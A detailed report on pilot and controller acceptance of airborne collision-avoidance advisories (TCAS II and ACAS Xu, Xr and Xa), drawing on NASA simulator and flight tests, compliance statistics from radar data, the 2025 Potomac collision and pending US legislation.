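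Before testing ACAS Xu, NASA tried a DAA system alongside TCAS II. In *An Interoperability Concept for Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Systems*, Rorie and Fern had six drone pilots and four commercial pilots fly a simulated Reaper, a large military drone, from a ground station. Each pilot flew 64 encounters. In half of them, the other aircraft swerved towards the drone at the last moment, which made a loss of well clear or an RA almost unavoidable. When pilots had the full warning time, they manoeuvred early, and only one of 240 encounters led to a corrective RA.

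The swerving encounters produced 235 corrective RAs, and the pilots followed 225 of them, or 96%. In nine of the ten they did not follow, a second aircraft without a transponder was in the direction of the RA. TCAS II cannot detect such an aircraft, but the pilots could see it on the DAA display. The researchers had designed these encounters so that obeying TCAS II would create a new conflict. In the tenth case, the pilot had already begun a manoeuvre when the RA came.

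Rorie and Fern had not expected such high compliance, which is well above what radar studies find in service. They suggest that it was high because remote pilots cannot see the other aircraft and decide that it will pass safely, every first intruder was on course for a collision or close to it, the training gave RAs priority, and the display hid guidance that contradicted the RAs. The 96% compliance rate therefore reflects these conditions as much as the pilots' opinion of TCAS II, and most of the conditions recur in the experiments with ACAS X. The pilots also often added their own turn to the climb or descent that TCAS II commanded, so they were already familiar with blended manoeuvres.

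### Sixteen remote pilots and ACAS Xu

In March 2019 NASA ran a small preliminary test of how to present ACAS Xu's RAs. *ACAS-Xu Run 5 HITL (June 2019) SC-228 WG 1.3 Results Outbrief* (Monk, Keeler and colleagues, 2020) reports that pilots took an average of 4.5 seconds to send a vertical manoeuvre to the aircraft, 7.4 seconds to send a turn, and 9.1 seconds to send both at once. The limit is 5 seconds for a first RA and 2.5 seconds for later ones, but the pilots were no quicker with later ones. Part of the delay came from having to enter each heading or altitude by hand at the ground station.

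A second problem appeared when the team connected the real logic. The target heading changed about once a second, according to NASA's July 2019 presentation *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Integration in the National Airspace System (NAS) Project*. A pilot could hardly enter one heading before the next replaced it.

Before the main experiment, NASA changed the ground station to fill in the commanded value automatically, so that the pilot only had to click "Send", and to pass on a new target heading at most once every 5 seconds. Neither aid was part of ACAS Xu, so the good response times in the main experiment are results for ACAS Xu used with both aids.

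Sixteen active-duty pilots of uncrewed aircraft took part in an experiment in June 2019. Each flew a simulated Reaper at 160 knots through Californian airspace in four sessions of about 45 minutes. The pilots talked by radio with retired controllers, answered chat messages, and dealt with other traffic and imperfect sensor data. Every session included six scripted conflicts. Some of the other aircraft broadcast their positions and were visible from 20 nautical miles away, but the drone could detect others only with its own radar, within 6.7 nautical miles.

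An RA occurred in 207 encounters. It was purely horizontal in 139, purely vertical in 14, and involved both dimensions in the other 54. The pilots responded to a first RA in 2.9 seconds on average and met the 5-second limit 97% of the time. They responded to later RAs about as quickly, but met the stricter 2.5-second limit only 70% of the time.

Pilots followed 64 of 68 vertical RAs and about nine in ten first horizontal RAs, but only 51% of the later target headings. The published account, *A human-in-the-loop evaluation of ACAS Xu* (Rorie, Smith and colleagues, 2020), also reports this sharp drop. A horizontal RA had four or five target headings on average, even with the 5-second limit on updates. When a new heading appeared, pilots were usually still turning the right way and saw no reason to send it, typically explaining that they were "already headed that direction."

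These pilots followed the spoken command, "Turn right", but not the heading shown on the screen. Counting this as non-compliance overstates their resistance to the advisory. Their response could still matter for safety, since an aircraft that stops turning at an outdated heading may not have turned as far as the advisory required.

In encounters that began with a DAA alert, the pilots lost well clear 5% of the time when the other aircraft broadcast its position and 35% of the time when only the radar could detect it. Most of the difference was due to timing. The pilots needed about 17 seconds to choose a manoeuvre, ask the controller and send the command, but the radar's short range gave them an average of only 16 seconds before the RA. In 37 of 65 radar-only encounters, the RA came before the pilot had acted. Six of the nine losses against aircraft that broadcast their positions resulted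 from an error in the ground station, which converted safe vertical speeds into altitudes and marked some unsafe altitudes as safe. The losses were slight because the pilots responded quickly to RAs.

The pilots' ratings were generally favourable. In *UAS Pilot Assessments of Display and Alerting*, Smith, Rorie and colleagues report average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, of 4.5 for the effectiveness of the alerts and guidance, 4.2 for their clarity, 4.1 for their reasonableness and 3.8 for the stability of the RAs. The paper describes the timing as ideal, but the average was 2.31 on a scale where 1 meant too early, 2 ideal and 3 too late, so more pilots must have chosen "too late" than "too early".

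The experiment also compared two display layouts, one with the traffic and guidance on the same screen as the aircraft's controls and one with them on a separate screen. Most pilots (88%) preferred the single screen, and they found it less frustrating and less mentally demanding, but their response times were practically the same with both layouts.

Pilots accepted that the computer chose the manoeuvre and considered it necessary for the commands to be filled in automatically, but most opposed letting the aircraft fly RAs without their approval. They wanted to press "Send" themselves so that they could stop an undesirable manoeuvre.

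The next version of the logic, Run 5.1, limited heading updates in a way similar to the limit NASA had built into the display. In a quick trial with a researcher as the pilot and 12 RAs, the first update came after about 11 seconds instead of 5, but later ones still followed every 4 or 5 seconds. Monk and colleagues suggest commanding a larger turn at the start so that fewer corrections are needed. The FAA wants the system to speak each new heading aloud. The pilots in the experiment heard no such announcements and did not want them, so their ratings may be more favorable than those of pilots who will hear every update.

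### Flying the advisory by hand or automatically

ACAS Xr, the version for helicopters and other rotorcraft, brought the same functions to pilots on board. In *Helicopter Pilot Assessments of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System XR*, Smith, Rorie and colleagues tested it with 12 helicopter pilots in a simulator that represented an electric air taxi. Each pilot flew ten encounters in which the aircraft carried out RAs automatically and ten in which the pilot flew them manually. In these encounters, pilots were told to ignore the earlier DAA alerts, because responding to them would have prevented most of the RAs. They could use those alerts in ten further encounters.

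The aircraft began an automatic manoeuvre within a second, and pilots flying by hand began theirs after 2 seconds on average, so automation saved very little time. The remote pilots in the March 2019 test took far longer, but they used a keyboard and mouse, whereas these pilots had a hand on the control stick. The case for automatic response therefore depends on the controls at least as much as on the pilot.

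No encounter ended in a near mid-air collision (NMAC). In the first two sets of encounters, about two-thirds of the RAs were purely horizontal. The first target heading required a turn of about 64° on average, and the last one about 111°. At the standard rate of 3° per second, a 111° turn takes 37 seconds, so a pilot could still be turning when the two aircraft would have met if neither had manoeuvred.

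Nine of the 12 pilots complained that horizontal RAs lasted too long, changed too often or demanded too large a turn. Eight thought the system relied too much on turns when a climb or descent would have been quicker. They often explained that in some crossing encounters the commanded turn took them in the same direction as the other aircraft, so the two flew along together and the conflict lasted longer.

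Across the whole experiment, pilots deliberately contradicted 20 RAs, about 7% of the total.

| Reason for contradicting the RA | Cases |
|---|---|
| A descent was taking the aircraft too close to the ground | 10 |
| The turn had already gone far enough, in the pilot's view | 3 |
| The pilot preferred a climb or descent to the commanded turn | 3 |
| The pilot returned to course before the RA ended | 2 |
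| The pilot ignored a vertical RA added to a horizontal one | 2 |

This version of ACAS Xr had no terrain data, so it could not account for the danger involved in half of the refusals. Pilots were as likely to contradict an RA when the aircraft was flying it as when they were flying it themselves. They switched off the automatic manoeuvre in 8 of 120 encounters, again mainly because of terrain, and the automatic return to course in 14 of 120, typically because the autopilot was about to complete a full circle and meet the same aircraft again.

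Seven of the 12 helicopter pilots preferred automatic response and five preferred to fly by hand. The remote pilots in 2019 rated automatic response less favourably, but they had never tried it, whereas the helicopter pilots had watched it work flawlessly ten times and could override it by moving the stick. The difference could also be due to chance, because both groups were small.

Despite the complaints, the pilots rated the RA alerts and guidance at 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness. People can evidently like having a collision-avoidance system but dislike many of the turns it commands, so a questionnaire only about the system as a whole would not reveal their dislike of the turns.

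### Refusals that were justified

NASA then put six pilots in a full-motion simulator with visible traffic and turbulence. NASA's *Hazard Perception & Avoidance (HPA) Assured Vehicle Automation 1 Sim* (2023) gives the results for cruising flight, hovering and landing approaches. Each pilot used two modes: one that resembled TCAS II, with a traffic advisory (TA) before the RA, and one that used the DAA alerts and their yellow bands. Pilots flew the RAs by hand in both modes.

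| Phase and mode | RAs refused or changed | Most common reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, TA mode | 11 of 60 | Disagreed with "Level off" (5) |
| Cruise, DAA mode | 2 of 19 | No common reason |
| Hover, TA mode | 8 of 60 | Climbed or descended against "Level off" (3) |
| Hover, DAA mode | 15 of 35 | Stopped or reversed a descent near the ground (13) |
| Approach, DAA mode | 11 of 60 | Climbed or descended against "Level off" (9) |

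On approach, the TA mode suppressed all RAs. In the other five combinations, pilots refused or changed about one RA in five, far more than in the earlier experiments. The rate was 43% for hovering in DAA mode, which does not show that DAA alerts made pilots less cooperative, because the two modes also handled low altitude differently. The TA mode never commanded a descent below 750 ft, while the DAA mode used a radar altimeter to decide, so it issued more descents. Several pilots felt trapped between an aircraft above and the ground below.

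Seventeen of the 47 refusals were of "Level off". The pilots thought it was the wrong response to another aircraft at or near their own altitude. The approach encounters support this view, since two of them ended in an NMAC after the pilots had complied with "Level off". NASA described the guidance in some of these encounters as ineffective and announced that the next version would no longer issue "Level off" against aircraft near an airport and would keep a larger margin above terrain.

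So some of the refusals recorded here were better decisions than compliance would have been. Users may follow every advisory because the advisories are very good or because they have stopped checking them, so anyone who measures acceptance by compliance also has to know whether each advisory should have been followed.

Pilots who chose their own manoeuvres could also fail to avoid the other aircraft. In two encounters on approach with only TAs, the pilot saw the other aircraft and chose a manoeuvre, but an NMAC still occurred.

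Even so, the six pilots gave the system an average of 4.5 out of 5 for keeping sufficient separation. They were evenly split on which mode they preferred. Those who favoured the TA mode found its display less cluttered. But all six said the yellow bands had influenced their decisions, by showing them options or by confirming or correcting their first reaction.

### Two test pilots in the air

In October 2023 NASA flew ACAS Xr for the first time, on a modified Sikorsky helicopter over Long Island Sound, with a second helicopter as the intruder. Two NASA test pilots took turns evaluating the system in 33 planned encounters, and safety pilots could take over at any time. Rorie and Smith report that neither evaluating pilot overrode any RA.

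These flights are limited evidence of pilot acceptance. The pilots refused none of the 22 RAs, but even if each RA were an independent trial, which is a generous assumption with two pilots, that result would be compatible with a true refusal rate as high as 13%. The helicopter also flew most of the RAs at cruising speed automatically, so complying often meant leaving the automation alone. It stayed above 1,500 ft, so terrain gave the pilots no reason to refuse.

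The pilots complied with the guidance in three encounters where they judged it inappropriate. In one, ACAS Xr continued a turn until the helicopter had changed direction by 122° and was flying the same way as the intruder. In the other two, a climb RA changed to "Level off" after a few seconds and then back to a climb. The pilots thought the helicopter had not yet gained enough height to justify levelling off, and the switching made ACAS Xr seem unreliable to them.

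Rorie and Smith offer several explanations for why the pilots complied anyway. The situation may never have become dangerous enough for them to intervene, they could see the other helicopter, and the formality of a flight test may have made them more willing to let the system continue. In another encounter, the test conductor called off the run after ACAS Xr commanded a descent and then "Level off" while the intruder was still descending towards the helicopter.

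Some flights began at only 20 knots, and the pilot had to speed up as well as turn or climb. On these flights, pilots took about 7 seconds to respond, compared with 2 seconds at cruising speed, but not because they were reluctant to comply. The spoken RA did not mention speed, and both pilots asked for it to begin with a command such as "Accelerate".

Pilots strongly praised the early DAA guidance for letting them check a manoeuvre against the yellow bands before flying it, which they said made them more confident. But the bands tended to move as the helicopter turned, so a heading that had looked safe became unsafe before the helicopter reached it. The pilots found this frustrating, made larger turns than they otherwise would have, and trusted the system less. Developers told the researchers that the behaviour may be unavoidable.

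For intruders near an airport, ACAS Xr alerts later to avoid nuisance alerts. The pilots noticed this and objected that RAs at about 1 nautical mile left no margin for a slow or wrong response. Both needless and late alerts can reduce users' trust in a system, and reducing needless alerts tends to increase late ones.

### What a simulated remote pilot leaves out

Simulations of ACAS Xa can represent the pilot by a delay, an acceleration and a vertical rate. A remote pilot using DAA guidance also has to choose a direction and how far to go, perhaps ask a controller, and judge when to return to course.

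In *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems*, Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean (2024) built a model of a remote pilot with 26 adjustable settings, or 40 when it includes randomness, and tested how much the results for ACAS Xu depend on them. The simulated pilot changes to the nearest heading or vertical rate outside the yellow bands, then heads back towards the planned route as soon as the bands allow. They simulated 72 encounters between two drones on a collision course, both with ACAS Xu, and repeated each one ten times with random sensor errors.

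| What both simulated pilots do | Well clear lost, perfect sensors | Well clear lost, sensor errors |
|---|---|---|
| Follow all guidance and RAs promptly | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| The same, but take 10 seconds longer to consult a controller | 8.3% | 3.9% |
| Follow only horizontal guidance and RAs, promptly | 13.9% | 11.8% |
| The same, with the 10-second delay | 27.8% | 19.9% |
| Ignore the early guidance and follow only RAs | 75.0% | 69.4% |

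The aircraft, encounters and logic are the same in every row, but ACAS Xu keeps the drones well clear almost every time with some assumed pilots and fails in most encounters with others. A published success rate therefore means little unless the assumptions about the pilot are published too. Stroeve and colleagues note that an earlier evaluation by the system's developers did not describe these assumptions.

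Faster pilot responses are not always better, either. In one encounter, two drones flew at 120 knots on courses 45° apart, one climbing and the other descending. When each pilot's commands took 14.5 seconds to have an effect, the drones wavered but got past each other. With a delay of 4.5 seconds, they still had not done so when the simulation ended, five minutes after the planned meeting point. Each drone repeatedly turned away, the bands receded, the pilot steered back towards the route, and the bands reappeared. Computer scientists call this livelock, a state in which both sides keep reacting but neither makes progress.

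Two features of ACAS Xu contribute to the livelock. It coordinates RAs between aircraft but not its earlier guidance, so both drones may dodge the same way. It also has no information about either aircraft's destination and gives no advice on when to return to the route. In ten repetitions with sensor errors, the random disturbances broke the livelock seven times. This helps explain the table's odd result that imperfect sensors often improve performance.

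Stroeve and colleagues acknowledge that no sensible pilot would weave back and forth for minutes. Their simulated pilots ignore right-of-way rules and have no controller to resolve conflicts, and 72 idealized encounters do not validate ACAS Xu. But the designers also tuned ACAS Xu with simulated pilots, so it may also reflect the biases of a pilot model.

In *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems*, Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues (2026) showed nine professional remote pilots videos of encounters in which the simulated pilot followed ACAS Xu's horizontal bands. The pilots rated how much they agreed with its turns. Average agreement ranged from 58 to 75% for the first turn but fell as low as 42% once the aircraft began to weave. Many would have turned right at the start and passed behind the other aircraft, whereas the simulated pilot turned left. Some found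 the weaving quite acceptable.

The same pilots saw an alternative system that draws a complete route around the other aircraft and back to the destination. Eight of the nine preferred it and the ninth had no preference. They also rated it higher for competence and trust. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ACAS Xu. Stroeve's research centre developed the alternative, which has access to the planned routes of both aircraft. The ACAS Xu videos also showed the model pilot weaving, which a real pilot using the same bands could have avoided. The study included no RAs. The study is better evidence that real pilots disagree with the model pilot than that they would reject ACAS Xu in use.

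### How much applies to airliners

Much of what pilots disliked in these experiments cannot happen with ACAS Xa. It issues no horizontal RAs, so the complaints about long turns and shifting headings do not apply. Such turns would not suit an airliner anyway, because turning at 3° per second requires a bank of 18° at 120 knots but about 51° at 450 knots, far steeper than airliners normally fly. Terrain was the most common reason for refusing an RA in the simulator studies of ACAS Xr, but it matters much less with ACAS Xa, which issues no RAs close to the ground.

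The objections to "Level off" are more relevant, since ACAS Xa uses that command in many situations where TCAS II would command a climb or descent. But the helicopter pilots objected when they were at about the same altitude as the other aircraft or had not finished climbing away from it, whereas an airline crew typically gets "Level off" when it was about to level off anyway. The switch from a climb to "Level off" and back, which the test pilots found unconvincing, should also be rare if the finished ACAS Xa weakens its RAs as seldom as the 2013 version did. An airline crew told to level off with another aircraft close by might still react as the helicopter pilots did, and a simulator test could check this.

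Response times are the least transferable result. Each remote pilot in 2019 had about 13 RAs in three hours, and each helicopter pilot in the comparison of manual and automatic response had 20 in less than two hours of flying. An airline pilot may go years without one. Smith and colleagues say their times are probably the fastest one can reasonably expect, because the RAs came in quick succession and the pilots had little else to do. Pilots who know an RA is coming are also not startled by it and do not have to remember training from months ago.

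NASA's accounts of the experiments also describe no encounter in which a controller told the pilot to do the opposite of the RA, as happened before the collision at Überlingen. The ACAS Xr studies had no controllers, and those in the ACAS Xu study were cooperative and familiar with this kind of research. Most participants decided alone, whereas an airliner has two pilots who may disagree, as the Tupolev's crew did at Überlingen.

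No experiment tested the same pilots in the same encounters with both TCAS II and a version of ACAS X. Remote pilots followed 96% of RAs from TCAS II in one study and 94% of vertical RAs from ACAS Xu in another, but the studies used different encounters, displays and training, so the similar rates are weak evidence that pilots accept the two systems equally. A fair test for airliners would need to compare ACAS Xa with TCAS II, using airline crews in a two-pilot cockpit and RAs that come rarely and without warning from the experimenters.

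## How airline crews respond to advisories in service

No airline has yet put ACAS Xa into service, so the evidence on how airline crews respond to resolution advisories (RAs) comes from TCAS II. Crews follow many of its RAs late, weakly or not at all. Estimates of the share they do not follow range from about a tenth to more than a third, depending on the airspace, the type of RA and what counts as a response.

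### ACAS Xa has approval but no users

The FAA's technical standard for ACAS Xa equipment took effect in February 2020, and in March 2022 the agency stopped accepting applications for new TCAS II designs. SESAR had expected airlines to begin installing ACAS Xa between 2020 and 2023. But nobody had applied to certify ACAS Xa equipment, and the FAA had certified none, according to *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023), a set of slides for an FAA workshop in September 2023.

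European rules were one obstacle to installing ACAS Xa. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* made it an additional way to meet the international carriage requirement, but Europe still required TCAS II version 7.1. Boeing and Airbus would not install a system that they could not certify for Europe, according to *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board. A European regulation removed that obstacle in March 2025. However, no rule requires airlines to replace TCAS II, and manufacturers may keep producing their existing TCAS II units indefinitely.

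The NTSB found in January 2026 that no operational ACAS Xa systems were flying. The FAA had not certified any commercial version by March, according to the aviation news outlet The Air Current, and in June AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026) still described ACAS Xa as not yet deployed. Cam Morast, a product manager at the equipment maker ACSS, told AIN that without a new mandate the industry would not see it until 2035 to 2040, because current US rules require it only on entirely new aircraft types. ACSS appeared to be the only major avionics company making ACAS X equipment, and it planned to certify Xu in 2027 and Xr around 2029, before Xa.

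Bianco's May 2026 trade article, *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*, gives the opposite account, saying that ACAS Xa is already replacing TCAS II on commercial aircraft. It names no airline, aircraft type or certified product. It also says the onboard tables are compressed with neural networks, a method the published system does not use. The accident investigators and the manufacturer are better placed to know, and Bianco may have mistaken regulatory approval for installation. There is no sign of a certified product, so an airline is very unlikely to have started using ACAS Xa in the second half of 2026.

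The known obstacles to ACAS X are regulatory and commercial, and almost no airline pilot has had the chance to form an opinion of it, so the delay is not evidence that pilots rejected it.

### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 a regional jet on approach to Reagan National Airport collided with an Army helicopter about 300 ft above the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The jet carried TCAS II version 7.0, and the helicopter had no collision-avoidance system. The jet's crew received a traffic advisory (TA) about 19 seconds before impact but had no resolution advisory (RA) to follow or refuse, because TCAS II issues none below about 900 ft during a descent.

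The altitude limit exists to prevent nuisance alerts. When engineers designed TCAS, the equipment could not distinguish airborne aircraft from those waiting on the ground to take off, so arriving crews received RAs against aircraft on the runway. The NTSB points out that modern transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, but the limit has not changed. ACAS Xa has the same limits, which The Air Current attributes to a wish to keep the system consistent for crews trained on TCAS II.

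Lowering the limit would extend protection to the airspace around airports, where the risk of collision is highest. It would also produce RAs when the crew is busy and the aircraft may not be able to climb or descend fast enough. According to FAA figures quoted by The Air Current, pilots' compliance with RAs already drops significantly closer to the ground.

The NTSB recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new and existing aircraft that must now carry TCAS. It also asked the FAA to study lower altitude limits and to have traffic advisories announce where the other aircraft is. The alert "Traffic, traffic" gives no direction, so a pilot has to look down at the display to find out where to look outside.

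Congress considered two competing bills. The Senate's ROTOR Act centred on ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast, and asked the FAA only for a plan to introduce ACAS X. It failed in the House by one vote in February 2026. In April the House passed its own ALERT Act by 396 votes to 10, according to CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*.

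The U.S. House of Representatives' *Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) goes much further, and would have the FAA require ACAS Xa by the end of 2031 on every aircraft that must now carry TCAS, with a possible two-year extension. If the bill became law at the end of 2026 and each step took the maximum time, the final rule would appear around August 2030, leaving airlines only about 16 months to refit their fleets unless the FAA granted the extension.

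On 17 November 2026 two leading senators announced that the House and Senate had agreed to require ADS-B In on civil aircraft. *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (Funk, 2026) reports that the provisions for military aircraft were still unresolved and that Senator Ted Cruz expected the bill to pass before the end of the year. It is unclear whether the compromise keeps the House's deadline for ACAS Xa. If it does, the first evidence of how airline crews respond to it could arrive in the early 2030s. Otherwise the evidence may take until the second half of that decade.

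### How often crews receive and follow RAs

Much of what analysts know about TCAS II in service comes from RA downlink, in which an aircraft's transponder sends details of an RA to ground radars. Analysts then compare the RA with how the aircraft moved. Stroeve's *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (2023) brings together several such studies. One estimated that RAs occur 3.4 times a day in core European airspace, or once every 7,259 flight hours.

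In a worldwide survey of 3,800 pilots, 36.5% had experienced at least one RA in the previous five years. This fits the European rate, at which a pilot flying 660 hours a year would have about that chance of an RA in five years.

The table shows what the studies found about compliance.

| Evidence | What it covers | RAs not followed |
|---|---|---|
| US radar data, 2008–2016 | 80,955 encounters near 20 large airports in which the first RA was to climb or descend | 38% (42% of climbs, 31% of descents) |
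| FAA figures quoted in 2026 | Climb and descend RAs | 35% of climbs, 30% of descents |
| European radar data | 1,176 RAs of all types | 10% of first RAs (27% of climbs and descents) |
| Pilot survey | 3,800 pilots in 95 countries | About 11%, as estimated from their answers |

The European figures include cases in which crews flew opposite to the RA, but not weak responses, which made up another 31%. In a weak response, the pilot changed the vertical speed in the right direction but by too little or too gently.

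The survey estimate is close to the European figure for all RAs, but this may be partly a coincidence. Pilots can report only the failures they remember and are willing to admit, and a pilot who responded weakly may believe they followed the RA.

### What counts as following an RA

The European analysts judged each response 8 seconds after the RA, which leaves little margin for a late start. From level flight, a pilot with the standard delay and acceleration reaches the required 1,500 ft/min just over 8 seconds after the RA, after climbing about 40 ft. A pilot who starts one second later is climbing at only about 950 ft/min at 8 seconds, and the analysts could count that as a weak response.

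Radar makes the judgment harder because it typically updates only every 4 seconds. The analyst sees the aircraft two or three times during the period that matters and may not know exactly when the RA began, so some of the 31% may have been competent responses that came slightly late.

Data recorded on board are more precise but much scarcer. Stroeve's 2023 study cites an analysis of 79 resolution advisories at four European airlines between 2002 and 2004. The pilots' average response delay was close to the standard 5 seconds, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 seconds, and most pilots accelerated more gently than the standard assumes. If the delays follow a normal distribution, about a quarter of these pilots took longer than 6 seconds. Ordinary variation between pilots could therefore explain many of the weak responses.

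The definition of following an RA changes the result more than any of these measurement problems. European crews moved in the right direction on about 90% of first RAs, but they also reached the required rate in time on at most about 59%. The stricter definition is the relevant one for safety because the logic depends on the full manoeuvre. The looser one is more informative about acceptance, since a pilot who climbs too gently has not rejected the advice to climb.

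A climb or descend RA nearly always requires the crew to do something new, but a "Level off" RA often arrives when the autopilot is about to level the aircraft anyway, so a crew that does nothing can appear to have complied. The 27% for climbs and descents is therefore a better guide to how European crews respond when an RA interrupts the flight, and a fairer comparison with the 38% from US airports.

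Failing to follow an RA is not always a mistake. In the survey, 15% of the reasons pilots gave were that the RA ended before they could respond, and 11% were that the aircraft was close to the ground. By far the most common reason, at 45%, was that they had seen the other aircraft or were already avoiding it, which the rules do not allow as an exception. This last group of answers is the clearest sign of disapproval in the service record, because the pilots understood the command but trusted their own eyes more.

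European crews followed later resolution advisories (RAs) in an encounter considerably better than the first. By then a crew is alert and probably flying by hand. This result eases SESAR's concern that pilots might not respond reliably when an RA changes, but it combines all types of change, so it does not show how crews handle reversals.

### Whether needless RAs cause non-compliance

More than 80% of recorded US alerts arise in normal operations, and three situations account for many of these. Removing unnecessary resolution advisories will improve compliance only if they discourage crews from complying.

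- **Level-offs.** When one aircraft climbs or descends quickly towards a level 1,000 ft from another, TCAS II may issue an RA to the aircraft in level flight as well. That crew has done nothing to cause the alert and cannot prevent it. The NTSB notes that such RAs still occur despite changes to the logic.
- **Visual separation.** Pilots who have each other in sight may legally pass much closer than TCAS II allows for, because its logic takes no account of the arrangement.
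- **Parallel approaches.** Aircraft landing side by side on closely spaced runways can look like a threat to each other.

Crews comply less often in the United States, where resolution advisories (RAs) are also more common. The 20 American airports in the radar study produced about 25 encounters with climb or descend RAs a day, compared with 3.4 RAs of all types a day in core European airspace. American crews have therefore had far more opportunity to learn that RAs are often unnecessary.

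This is weak evidence of cause and effect. The American data come from the areas around airports, where crews are busy, close to the ground and often in sight of the other aircraft. Each of these conditions could lower compliance even if every RA were necessary. The two studies may also have defined a response differently, and the figures don't show that the same crews who received needless RAs later ignored necessary ones.

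The reason crews comply less with climb RAs is also uncertain. A crew descending to land may have to abandon the approach to obey a climb RA, and would be reluctant to do so for an aircraft it can see. That reluctance could come from distrust of TCAS II or from wanting to avoid a missed landing.

According to The Air Current, some studies indicate that pilots respond more readily when they receive fewer nuisance alerts, but there is no definitive explanation for why compliance is not higher. In Europe, an average pilot goes years between RAs, so personal experience of nuisance alerts is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though distrust could still spread through colleagues' stories or training. A stronger test of whether nuisance alerts reduce compliance would compare how the same crews, or crews on the same routes, responded before and after a change that removed needless RAs. Introducing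 ACAS Xa would allow this comparison if airlines and regulators recorded compliance from the start.

Crews can also avoid RAs by setting TCAS II to TA-only mode, in which it points out traffic but gives no commands. This removes useful RAs as well as needless ones. The other aircraft's system can still issue an RA, but has no manoeuvre to coordinate it with. Compliance studies miss crews who use this mode because their aircraft issue no RAs to follow. Data are lacking on how often crews choose TA-only mode because of nuisance RAs, so the claim that nuisance RAs lead crews to do so is more speculative than the claim about non-compliance.

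### A command that crews misunderstood

Some non-compliance has a simpler cause, which is the wording of the advisory. Earlier versions of TCAS II used the command "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" only to tell pilots to reduce their rate of climb or descent. The words did not include a direction, so the pilot had to read the direction and the target rate from the display.

Some crews did the opposite of what the advisory instructed and climbed or descended faster, towards the aircraft they were supposed to avoid. They were trying to obey but misunderstood the advisory's confusing wording, although in the radar data they appear to have defied the system.

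Version 7.1 replaced the command with "Level off, level off". The new command is less flexible, because it always requires level flight, whereas the old one could limit a climb to 2,000 ft/min. But a pilot can follow the new command correctly without working out which way to adjust.

Some aircraft still use the old wording. European rules require version 7.1, but Maggard lists version 7.0 among the systems that US rules still accept, and the jet in the Washington collision carried version 7.0. Comparisons of American and European compliance may therefore involve crews who hear different commands.

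ACAS Xa keeps the clearer wording, which can prevent misunderstandings but not objections like the one that led helicopter pilots in NASA's simulator to refuse to follow "Level off" advisories.

### How much a missing response matters

Conventional safety studies treat non-response in a simple way. They simulate every encounter once with both pilots following their RAs and once with one pilot ignoring them, then combine the results:

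P(R) = R × P(both respond) + (1 − R) × P(one does not respond)

Here P is the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) and R is the assumed probability of a response. The formula leaves out encounters in which neither pilot responds.

Stroeve's 2023 study instead used an agent-based simulation, which models each aircraft, its sensors and its pilot separately and repeats every encounter with random variations. A sensor error or a slow pilot response changes how the aircraft moves, which affects the measurements and advisories in the next second. The study compared TCAS II version 7.1 with a development version of ACAS Xa in several sets of artificial encounters.

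Pilot performance contributed most to the remaining risk, followed by the type of encounter and then sensor errors. Pilots who did not respond contributed much more to the risk than the difference between the two systems did.

A rough calculation from EUROCONTROL's 2022 risk ratios for two equipped aircraft shows why. If both crews complied, the ratio was about 0.2% with either system. If only one complied, it was 3.9% with TCAS II and 2.1% with ACAS Xa. If neither crew responds, the ratio is 100% by definition, because the systems change nothing. The table combines these figures, assuming that each crew decides independently.

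| Chance that each crew responds | Risk ratio with TCAS II | Risk ratio with ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| 62%, as in the US radar data | 16.4% | 15.5% |
| 70% | 10.7% | 10.0% |
| 90% | 1.9% | 1.5% |

At the lowest response rate, replacing TCAS II with ACAS Xa removes only about a twentieth of the remaining risk, because nearly all of that risk comes from the 14% of encounters in which neither crew responds. The conventional formula omits those encounters. It would put the remaining risk at 1.6% with TCAS II and 0.9% with ACAS Xa, which would make the benefit of the replacement look far larger than it is.

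These figures probably exaggerate the risk. Crews who ignore an RA when they can see the other aircraft passing safely may well respond when a collision is likely, but response rates in ordinary encounters do not show how often. Two crews in the same dangerous encounter may also behave more alike than the calculation assumes.

In the 2023 study, the bias in conventional estimates of NMAC probability was consistently larger for ACAS Xa than for TCAS II. Published comparisons may therefore overstate ACAS Xa's advantage. But the study covered a limited range of encounters and did not test the latest version of ACAS Xa, so it cannot show how large the overstatement is for the version airlines would install.

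If needless RAs do discourage crews from responding, ACAS Xa could improve safety more by getting crews to respond more often than by choosing better manoeuvres. In the table, raising the response rate from 62% to 70% reduces the risk about six times as much as changing the system does. Only service experience can show whether ACAS Xa would raise the response rate at all.

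## What controllers think of advisories and what they are shown

A crew that follows a resolution advisory (RA) exactly can still cause trouble for the air traffic controller, who sees the aircraft leave its assigned altitude and may not know why. There is less evidence about controllers than about pilots, and it is older. Most of it comes from European experiments between 2003 and 2006 on whether controllers should see TCAS II's RAs on their screens. A limited search found no study that asked controllers about ACAS X itself.

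### Finding out by radio

Controllers normally learn of an RA when the pilot reports it. Pilots must report only RAs that take them off their clearance, and they often fail to report even those. *RA Downlink* (2025), an article in the online aviation safety library SKYbrary, states that pilots report only 48% of climb and descend RAs. EUROCONTROL's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Resolution Advisory (RA) Downlink Workshop Report* (2009) gives about 50% for these RAs and about 20% for other types, many of which need no report. Controllers are left uninformed less often than these percentages suggest, because when both aircraft had an RA and one crew did not report it, the other crew often did.

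A pilot's report of an RA can also reach the controller too late to help. Belgocontrol's *TCAS RA Display to Controllers* (2017), a study by Belgium's air navigation service, says that en-route controllers who rely on these reports learn of an RA 29 seconds after it occurs, on average. TCAS II issues RAs at most about 35 seconds before the closest point of approach (CPA), so by then the aircraft are usually about to pass each other.

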